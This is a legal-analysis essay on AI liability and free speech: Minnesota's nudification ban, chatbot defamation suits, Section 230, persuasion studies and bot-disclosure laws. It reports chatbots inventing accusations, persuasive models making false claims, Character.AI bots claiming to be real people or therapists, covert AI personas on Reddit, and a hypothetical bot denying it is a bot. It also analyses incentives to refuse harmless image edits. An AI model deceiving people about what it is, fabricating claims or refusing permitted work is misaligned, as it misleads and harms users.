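Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image tool, Grok Imagine, sued on July 27. Its main complaint is that the law punishes even a company that forbids nudification and tries to prevent it. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), xAI reads the statute as making liability depend only on whether a user managed to create a covered image. The company's rules prohibit such images, and it has sued users who made them.

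Minnesota responded by citing xAI's own figures. In 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which had contributed to 244 arrests. The state argued that a company able to count this much abuse "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". This is a good argument that xAI was careless, but it does not justify the law's lack of a fault requirement, because a company with an excellent record would owe the same penalty for the same image.

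xAI also objects to how much the law covers. It has no exception for political, medical or artistic images, or for adults who want altered pictures of themselves. It may not even require nudity. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast, and the state accepts that the ban applies to someone who was photographed fully clothed and whom software then shows in a Speedo. One of xAI's examples is a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman.

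The state replied that people may still make the strongman in Photoshop, where others can more easily recognise him as fake, and that a couple who want a nude picture can take one. By pointing to Photoshop, the state concedes that the strongman is lawful speech but leaves satirists with a slower tool, much like banning printing presses while letting people copy pamphlets by hand. Slowing abuse has real value, since few people have the patience to forge pictures of 80 women, but the restriction equally slows satirists who cannot draw.

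The two sides also disagree about whether the law regulates speech at all. Minnesota calls Grok Imagine a tool and argues that any free speech rights belong to its users. It adds that xAI cannot speak for users who want to nudify people, because xAI bans them. But xAI could fairly claim a shared interest with the users who want the strongman. The claim that the law regulates only a tool's function is also doubtful, because a court has to look at the image to apply the law, as Justice Garman said of the Illinois law.

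xAI pointed to existing laws against sharing sexual deepfakes as an alternative. The state's best argument is that those laws respond to the images instead of preventing them. Someone has to discover an image before anyone can remove it, and more than half of victims do not know who made the image of them. If the injury begins when the image is created, a law against publishing it cannot prevent that injury.

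Some critics of xAI still think Minnesota's law goes too far. All Rise News reports that the ACLU's Minnesota branch and FIRE worried about its reach. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) contrasts the law with the state's narrower one on real intimate images, upheld in *Casillas*. The US Justice Department argued in a statement filed on August 18 that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law.

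### An injunction without reasons

The first rulings depended on timing. xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law overnight because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. On September 4 he also denied a preliminary injunction, finding that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

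On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put Minnesota's nudification ban on hold while it considers xAI's appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The order supports only cautious inferences. Minnesota had told the trial judge that anyone seeking to suspend a statute in the Eighth Circuit must show that they are likely to win. If the appeals judges applied that test, they probably thought xAI had the better case. They also evidently did not hold xAI's delay against it, although the same court had counted delay against Mary Franson in February.

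The appeal was still pending on November 4, when law professor Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it might settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable.

### Booksellers and video shops

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that imposed strict liability on booksellers. The ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in his shop, even if he did not know what was in it. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so the city could have punished a seller who knew. But the Court reasoned that a bookseller who was liable even without knowing a book's contents would stock only the books he had inspected, and his customers would lose lawful books along with obscene ones.

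The Eighth Circuit applied this reasoning in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992). Missouri had restricted the sale and rental of violent videos to minors. The court struck the law down partly because dealers could be guilty without knowing what a video contained. It held that a law that chills protected speech must include a knowledge requirement. *Webster* is the most difficult precedent for Minnesota because three-judge panels normally follow the court's earlier decisions.

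The state can try to distinguish these cases on the ground that its penalties are civil, but *Sullivan* was also a civil case, and a $500,000 penalty would frighten most companies more than a small criminal fine. The state could also point to copyright law, which holds a publisher liable for printing a plagiarised chapter even if it did so innocently. But copyright law has a fair use defence, and Minnesota's law has nothing similar.

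An AI company can have software examine every image before a user sees it, while a bookseller cannot read everything in his shop. xAI's model also makes the image, which no bookseller does. These differences justify expecting more of xAI than of a bookseller. But its checks can still fail, and a company that knows it will be liable for every failure has the same reason as the bookseller to refuse anything doubtful.

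Penalties of up to $500,000 per violation can give a company a financial reason to refuse harmless edits. Suppose a company processes one million image edits that fall under the law, and its safeguards fail once in every 100,000. The ten violations could bring up to $5 million in penalties, though a court could impose much less, and the victims could also sue. Now suppose the company can cut its failures from ten to five by refusing another 20,000 harmless edits. It would avoid up to $2.5 million in penalties, or up to $125 for each edit it refused, which is far more than it is likely to earn from one. If it considers only money, it will refuse harmless edits of holiday photos, medical illustrations and pictures of shirtless politicians.

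Something like this may have happened in Minnesota. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that after the law took effect, xAI disabled nudification for users in the state and said it was moderating over 10 percent more of their image-editing prompts. The figure comes from a company that was suing the state, and it does not separate harmless edits from those the legislature meant to stop.

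The calculation also makes the industry look safer than it is. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after xAI launched an editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. An advocate told the legislature that about 65 percent of the images made with the tool were sexualised. "Sexualised" covers more than "nudified", but safeguards with that record were failing far more often than once in 100,000. Minnesota's law distinguishes xAI from the careful company in the example only by counting images and letting a judge choose the size of each penalty.

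### Other fault rules for toolmakers

Most other laws make a toolmaker liable only if it is at fault in some way, and many base fault on the tool's purpose. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorisation. The 2025 text of the federal NO FAKES bill covered products that were primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, had little other commercial use, or were marketed for making such replicas.

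These tests cover an app that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan quoted to Minnesota legislators. They usually exclude general image models, which is good for satirists, but they do so no matter how careless the maker is. A popular model with weak safeguards can injure far more people than an obscure app made only for undressing people. An app's owner can also add a tool for restoring old photographs and dispute which purpose is primary, in which case marketing may be the best evidence. Grok Imagine offered a "Spicy" mode, which SpaceX, xAI's parent company, listed as a risk when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

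Texas requires even more proof of purpose. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in effect since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Developers of general-purpose products almost never have a sole intent of any kind, so this part of the law is useful only against dedicated nudification apps whose owners cannot point to another use.

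In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to prohibit anyone from supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of unlawful impersonation, meaning goods or services that the supplier knows or has reason to know someone will use for that purpose. The proposal would also extend to individuals the FTC's rule against posing as a business or government agency in commerce, which has been in effect since April 2024. The Commission had not adopted either change when its leadership changed in January 2025.

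It is hard to define what a supplier must have reason to know before it is liable. Every voice-cloning company has reason to know that some customer will commit fraud, and if that is enough, the rule is close to strict liability. The FTC faced this problem with Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. In 2024 it accused Rytr of supplying the means of deception, and the company accepted an order to stop offering the service. Two commissioners dissented because they thought the agency was condemning a tool that people might misuse. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside.

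The Supreme Court has also moved away from liability based on general knowledge, at least in copyright. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to their infringement. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that it encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve known infringers was not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the majority had limited liability more than necessary.

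*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not stop a state from writing a stricter rule about deepfakes, though it weakens one of Minnesota's analogies. The state had quoted *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, to argue that suing the distributor may be the only practical way to stop mass infringement. But the companies in *Grokster* lost because they had promoted their software for infringement, which is a form of intent, and Minnesota's law does not require intent.

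| Rule | What makes a toolmaker liable | Likely result for a general model that some people misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's nudification law | An unskilled user can make a covered image with it | Liable for each image |
| FTC's 2024 proposal | Knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use it for unlawful impersonation | Depends on how specific the knowledge must be |
| ELVIS Act | Its primary purpose or function is making unauthorised replicas | Usually not liable |
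| NO FAKES bill (2025 text) | Designed or marketed for unauthorised replicas of particular people, or has little other use | Usually not liable |
| *Cox v. Sony* (copyright only) | Encourages infringement or tailors the service to it | Not liable |
| TRAIGA (sexual deepfakes) | Its sole intent is making unlawful images | Not liable |

A legislature could adopt a rule between those at the top and bottom of this table. It could make a company liable if the company knew that its safeguards were repeatedly failing to stop a defined kind of image, or consciously disregarded that risk, and did not take available, workable precautions. Minnesota's evidence about Grok would be relevant under such a rule, while a company with one failure in 100,000 would have a defence. The rule would also include the knowledge requirement from *Webster*, although a court might insist on knowledge of a particular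 image. It would suit sexual images better than political ones, because a filter can recognise a naked body but cannot determine whether a fake speech will be used as a joke.

### When a chatbot invents an accusation

Lawsuits over false statements by chatbots isolate the question of fault, because no user asked for the false statement and no human wrote it. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist who covers firearms, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT described an invented complaint that identified Mark Walters, a radio host, as the group's treasurer and accused him of embezzlement. Walters had never been the treasurer and had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI in Georgia.

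Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. She gave several reasons, each of which would have been enough:

- Riehl could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about its limits, he had the real complaint, and he soon established that the accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them, and he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.
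- He was a public figure, and nobody at OpenAI knew of the statement or doubted it, so there was no actual malice.
- He had not suffered any harm.

The first reason should not become a general rule. If a standing warning that a chatbot makes mistakes meant that no one could reasonably believe it, no chatbot with such a warning could defame anyone. Companies also do not sell chatbots as sources of fiction, and Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. The second reason shows how Ayres and Balkin's standard might work. A plaintiff would have to identify, probably with an expert's help, a precaution that the company should have taken, and a company that had taken the usual precautions would often win.

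Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that the AI summary above Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Unlike Walters, Wolf River says that customers believed the false statement and cancelled contracts. If a court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it can recover those losses by proving only negligence.

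Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Meta before suing, to try to establish that the company knew about its chatbot's errors. The chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He says he told Meta in August 2024 and that the chatbot was still making false claims about him months later. He sued in April 2025, and Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google over different false claims, including accusations of sexual assault. Neither the settlement nor the new complaint set a legal precedent.

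His theory is still the most promising one for a public figure. Before a complaint, a company knows only that its model makes mistakes. Afterwards, people at the company know that the model is generating a specific false accusation about a specific person. If they ignore the complaint, a jury could find that they recklessly disregarded the truth.

A company cannot delete a false accusation from a model as a newspaper would delete a paragraph, because the model may generate it again in other words. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Jonathan Turley, a law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, both of whom it had once falsely linked to wrongdoing. Blocking a name prevents true accusations as well as false ones, so a politician could suppress true accusations by complaining often enough.

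### Section 230 and generated output

Section 230 probably does not cover what models generate. If it did, AI companies would be immune from most civil claims and state prosecutions over that output, and most of these questions about fault would not arise. The statute protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider", and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT composes a false accusation, OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for creating it, which would make OpenAI a content provider itself.

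During argument in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch similarly suggested that Section 230 does not protect AI that writes poetry or polemics, because such AI goes beyond selecting or organising what others have written. His remark was not a ruling, but Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, and OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters.

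An AI company would reply that its model is a neutral tool and that the user supplies the idea. This argument is most persuasive when the user supplies nearly everything, for example by typing a defamatory script for a synthetic voice to read, because the company did not write the accusation. But if the script accuses the mayor and the voice is a clone of the mayor's, the software contributes the part that makes the recording a false confession.

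Under the *Roommates* decision, a service loses its Section 230 immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. That rule would deny immunity to whoever removes the caption in case C. The same reasoning applies to nudification, because a user of Grok Imagine supplies an ordinary photograph and a request, and the model generates the naked body. Minnesota's statute does not affect Section 230, and xAI chose to challenge the statute under the First Amendment.

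A platform that only hosts a deepfake someone made elsewhere has a much stronger claim to immunity than a company whose model generated it, as the ruling against California's AB 2655 illustrates. With Grok, the same company can fill both roles, because people can easily make an image with it and post it on X. The company might then be immune for displaying the image but liable for making it.

### How AI companies distinguish parody from impersonation

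AI companies also set their own rules on the use of people's likenesses, and the First Amendment does not restrict those rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using someone's photorealistic image or voice without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which resembles the reasonable-viewer test. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, last revised in December 2024, before the current wave of state laws, forbids impersonating a person, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". This rule depends on whether the content is labeled and whether the user intends to deceive, and Google reserves the right to make exceptions for artistic, educational and documentary work. xAI's rules forbid users from nudifying real people or putting their likeness in a sexual setting, whether or not anyone would believe the result.

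These policies leave more room for satire than a ban on depicting real people would. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, it chose not to block pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. But the politicians most likely to opt out may be the ones who most deserve mockery.

Such policies are harder to enforce than to write because the company sees the user's request before anything is published. If a user asks for a realistic video of the mayor admitting to a bribe, the company cannot know whether the user will caption it "parody" or whether someone else will delete the caption. The user can also lie about his plans. A company that wants to allow parody could make the video less realistic or put a visible notice in the picture, where a reposter would have to crop or edit it out. Less realism would have ruined the Harris video, and a notice would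 have given Kohls the on-screen label that he went to court to avoid.

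## Persuasive chatbots and chatbots that pose as people

A company can put a visible notice in a video its model makes, but a conversation has no single place where a notice would cover every message. In case F, where a political group's chatbot messages voters as the mayor, the chatbot may disclose in its first message that a machine wrote it and still deny this in its fortieth.

A legislator might object to three things such a chatbot can do. It can persuade a voter to support the mayor. It can lie to persuade him, for example by saying that she halved crime when crime rose. It can also misrepresent who is speaking, by letting him think that the mayor or another person is writing. One conversation may include all three, but the government has very different powers over each.

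### Persuading, lying and posing

Persuasion is the hardest to regulate because political speech exists to change people's minds. A voter who changes his vote after hearing an argument has suffered no injury that the law recognises. The government also can't easily justify a restriction on the grounds that a chatbot is too persuasive. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about campaign spending, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively greater voice.

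Lying is somewhat easier to regulate. Under *Alvarez*, the government cannot punish a statement just because it is false, but it can punish a chatbot's operator for the same lies as anyone else, such as knowingly giving a false polling date. Chatbots weaken one argument for leaving other campaign lies alone, that a candidate's opponents will expose them. Opponents can see a television advertisement and answer it, but they cannot do the same for thousands of private conversations, each with different claims.

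Chatbots that pose as people are the easiest to regulate. A judge doesn't have to take a political side to decide whether a machine wrote a message, and the operator always knows whether one did. Requiring a short disclosure also doesn't restrict any argument made in the conversation.

The main objection is that people have a right to speak anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But an operator can disclose that a chatbot is a chatbot and still remain anonymous. The chatbot in case F also uses someone else's name, which is different from withholding one.

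### How well chatbots persuade

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes, the model supporting Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, but Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

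The models made some false claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims, a result that Vargiu and Nai (2025) single out as concerning in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

*Nature* published that work in December 2025, the same month that *Science* published a much larger study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The researchers also randomly varied the model's instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts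 and evidence.

Models told to use facts were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

But the most persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

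| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The evidence suggests that these chatbots persuade people by making many claims rather than by lying. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims than when they told it to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Models that made a great many claims also got more of them wrong.

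This finding complicates legislation. A chatbot barred from making false claims could make true ones instead and might persuade just as many people. Limiting how persuasive chatbots can be would suppress mostly accurate information, since about 70 percent of the claims were accurate even in the most persuasive combination.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result, that AI models persuaded people more effectively than skilled humans did. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat professional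 canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, a model persuaded people to give an average of almost 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the canvassers did.

The researchers then gave debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The debaters caught up only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its replies to about 50 words, down from almost 300. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

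Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that reached voters the day before an election would not need a lasting effect, but it would need their attention. The researchers paid their participants, who typically talked for 14 minutes, whereas many real voters would delete the first message.

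A state could copy the speed limit from this experiment and require political chatbots to write slowly and briefly. The rule would work by reducing how much information voters received, which would also make it vulnerable in court. A limit on how many facts a canvasser may mention would have the same problem.

### The Reddit experiment

Unlike the participants in these studies, the subjects of a University of Zurich experiment that began in November 2024 had not agreed to take part in research. Over about four months, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not disclose that a model had written the comments. Some were written as if by a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

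Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that comments tailored to the user's apparent age, sex, politics and other traits earned a delta about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for untailored comments and about 3 percent for ordinary users' comments. The comparison with ordinary users is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to answer the same posts. But the small gain from tailoring matches the result of the British experiments.

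The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment shows why posing as someone can be worse than only concealing that the writer is a machine. A writer who says he survived a rape and describes how the courts treated him is offering evidence, which is worthless if no such person exists. Similarly, when the chatbot posing as the mayor tells a voter, "I will keep your library open," the statement would be a promise if the mayor had made it, but it is at most a guess because it comes from a stranger's software.

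Knowing that a machine is speaking may not make people much harder to persuade. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew they were talking to a machine and still changed their minds. Earlier research on labelled policy messages also found no reduction in persuasion. A disclosure rule therefore restricts speech very little, but a state should defend it on the ground that people need to know whose promises and experiences they are hearing about, not by claiming that it protects voters from persuasion.

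### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes, which lawyers dispute. A model has no constitutional rights, so anyone who challenges a restriction on its output must rely on the rights of a person or a company.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, suggest three parties whose First Amendment rights might protect AI output. The first is the company, which chooses the training data and adjusts the model's answers much as a publisher directs a newspaper. They concede that this argument is difficult when the model writes something that nobody at the company could have predicted. The second is the user, who may create her own work with a model as she might with a camera. The third, and in their view the strongest, is the listener. Americans have a right to read Aristotle and foreign governments'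 propaganda, although neither dead authors nor foreign governments can claim First Amendment rights. A state that banned AI output about abortion would likewise deprive readers of arguments.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that nobody with rights is communicating. A video game's designer has a particular story to tell, but a company builds a general model so that it can produce almost any statement, including ones the company would reject. He compares the company to a parent, who is not the speaker when a child talks. Users do not express themselves through the model's answers either, because they ask to learn something they have not already thought of.

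Salib would still give AI output some protection, because it is useful to listeners and helps people write. But he would let the government regulate it far more easily, especially when it is false. The usual reason for protecting some false statements is that people might otherwise withhold true ones, and he argues that this reason doesn't apply when the speaker has no rights.

The two sides rely on different precedents about foreigners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which Volokh and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans submit a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which Salib cites, the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist because officials had given a legitimate reason, even though American academics wanted to hear him.

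*Lamont* is the closer comparison because the government's unusually broad power over who enters the country does not apply to chatbots. Salib's argument also faces the same objection as Ayres and Balkin's, that the people behind a program can fear lawsuits even though the program cannot.

The dispute matters less in case F than in most others because the political group has its own message and told the chatbot what to argue and whom to support. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) doubts that output becomes speech just because people listen to it, since the sound of a falling tree does not become speech when someone hears it. But it accepts that human speech stays protected when someone amplifies it through a model. The group can argue that it did this, even if it did not choose every sentence.

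The two sides are closest on disclosure. Volokh and colleagues think some disclosure rules for AI may be constitutional, because giving listeners more information fits well with a right that exists for their benefit. Salib would allow such rules more readily.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on the question came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. One chatbot imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google, alleging that the maker had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's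 Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that they compared the chatbots to characters in video games, which courts already protect. On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. They had to show how the chatbot resembled other media that courts protect, not just list those media.

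Her ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. She said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasises that qualifier. MTSU's Free Speech Center reported that she also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because a right to receive speech applies only if the output is speech. But a judge may reasonably want evidence about how a new product works before deciding that question.

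FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the judge's analysis as cursory. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed it. In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* concluded that courts had still given no definitive guidance. The next ruling may come from another Florida case, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

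Judges in the deepfake cases have treated AI-made videos as the speech of the people who made and posted them. That supports the political group in case F more than it supports Character.AI, which had no message for Setzer. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) in September, Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC said that some of a developer's choices are expressive and many are not. If courts agree with her, they will have to examine the specific choice a law regulates. A company that decides how its model should discuss abortion has a better free-speech claim than one that lets its model pose as a licensed therapist.

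### Five rules and what each must prove

Legislators have tried to regulate chatbots that deceive or manipulate people in several ways. The table shows how five rules would treat an honest role-play or parody bot, such as one on a comedy website that answers questions as an absurd version of the mayor.

| Rule | What the enforcer must prove | Effect on a role-play or parody bot |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2018) | Intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote | Lawful, because its maker does not intend to mislead anyone |
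| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | The operator of an AI companion did not tell users that it is not human, or did not repeat this every three hours | A companion needs the notice even if nobody is confused; a simple joke bot is probably not a companion |
| California's companion law, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | A reasonable person would think the companion was human, and the operator gave no clear notice; stricter rules apply to known minors | No notice for adults if it is obviously a bot |
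| California's AB 489 (in force since January 2026) | The system or its advertising implied that a licensed human was providing health care or advice | A joke doctor is probably lawful; a realistic "therapist" who gives advice is at risk |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act (in force since February 2025) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially and impair informed decisions, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely | Lawful unless it seriously harms someone |

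California's bot law is the most protective of speech, because prosecutors must prove deception about both the bot's identity and the content of its messages. An operator whose bot poses as a human but makes only true statements might escape liability. The Zurich researchers would too, because they were not selling anything or trying to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is also exempt. No court appears to have decided whether the law is constitutional.

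The companion laws do not require proof of intent, which is easier to justify because they mostly require a notice rather than ban a conversation. New York's applies to systems that simulate a continuing relationship, such as by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. People can become absorbed in a long conversation, so a single notice may not be enough, although repeated notices will irritate adults who know they are talking to software. Setzer's case suggests why one notice may fail. Character.AI displayed a reminder that its characters' statements were made up, while, according to Garcia, some of the characters insisted that they were real.

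People who falsely claim to be doctors have long risked prosecution under laws against professional impersonation. Patients rely on a licence because they cannot judge the treatment themselves. In August 2025, Illinois went further and banned AI from providing therapy at all, with fines of up to $10,000. That rule is harder to defend as a ban on deception because it also covers chatbots that disclose they are AI.

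Enforcement has so far relied mostly on older consumer protection law. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay pay $193,000 for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. That August, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that suit to become a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators which alleged problems to write laws about.

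Consumer protection law can apply to chatbots without a new theory of AI. But it covers what a business tells its customers, so it rarely applies to a political group that sells nothing.

Article 5 is the only one of the five rules written to regulate influence itself. It covers systems with either the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company may break it without intending to manipulate anyone. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

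Part of the test is whether the technique led someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, but any successful argument does that. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. The rule therefore depends on the words "manipulative" and "deceptive", and on its requirement of significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, lawful persuasion falls outside the rule, but the guidelines cannot make the boundary precise, because a chatbot that gives a voter 37 claims might be informing him or overwhelming him.

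A US court would probably find a similar law too vague to apply to political speech. The part about deceptive techniques might survive if a legislature limited it to specific lies and injuries, but the part about manipulation would let officials decide which arguments were too persuasive.

### Deciding case F: the mayor's chatbot

In the first version of case F, the chatbot opens with the message, "I'm an AI imitation of the mayor. She did not approve these messages." It repeats this whenever a voter asks. The group should be free to run the chatbot, even if it is more persuasive than any human volunteer. Voters know they are hearing a group's arguments in an imitation of the mayor's style, and they can stop replying.

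The second sentence of that message matters as much as the first. If the chatbot says only that it is an AI, a voter may reasonably conclude that the mayor set it up and stands behind its answers, since campaigns use chatbots too. The group would then have misled the voter about who is behind the chatbot, even though it disclosed the AI. Most bot-disclosure laws, including California's, miss this problem because they address only whether people know they are talking to a bot.

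An honest notice would not excuse everything the chatbot says. If it tells voters the wrong election date or invents a crime by the mayor's opponent, the rules on such false statements still apply, and liability would depend on whether the group knew they were false or ignored warnings. The mayor also does not have much of a claim over the use of her identity. The chatbot copies her manner in text, not her voice or face, so most replica laws do not cover it, and the group is campaigning rather than advertising a product.

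In the second version, a voter asks, "Is this really you?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, I'm typing this between meetings." A state should be able to punish the group if it designed the chatbot to give that answer. The statement is false, the group knows it, and the voter asked sincerely because the answer mattered to him. He may rely on promises that the mayor never made, and she may have to explain why she didn't keep them.

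California's law nearly covers this version. The instruction to deny being a bot would prove the intent to mislead, and the group plainly wants to influence votes. Prosecutors would also have to prove the second deception, about content. Invented promises would probably be enough, but the group would have a good defence if the chatbot only repeated the mayor's published policies. The law covers only public-facing websites and applications, so it may not cover ordinary text messages. A better statute would cover any medium and treat the false claim to be the candidate as enough for liability if the operator intended voters to believe it.

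Such a statute would still face a First Amendment challenge. The group would cite *Alvarez* and argue that a voter who receives accurate information from a chatbot posing as the mayor is not harmed. The state's best answer is that the voter can't judge a promise by who made it, and that courts have generally been more tolerant of laws against lies about who wrote or endorsed campaign material. The state's case would be strongest where the chatbot made commitments in the mayor's name.

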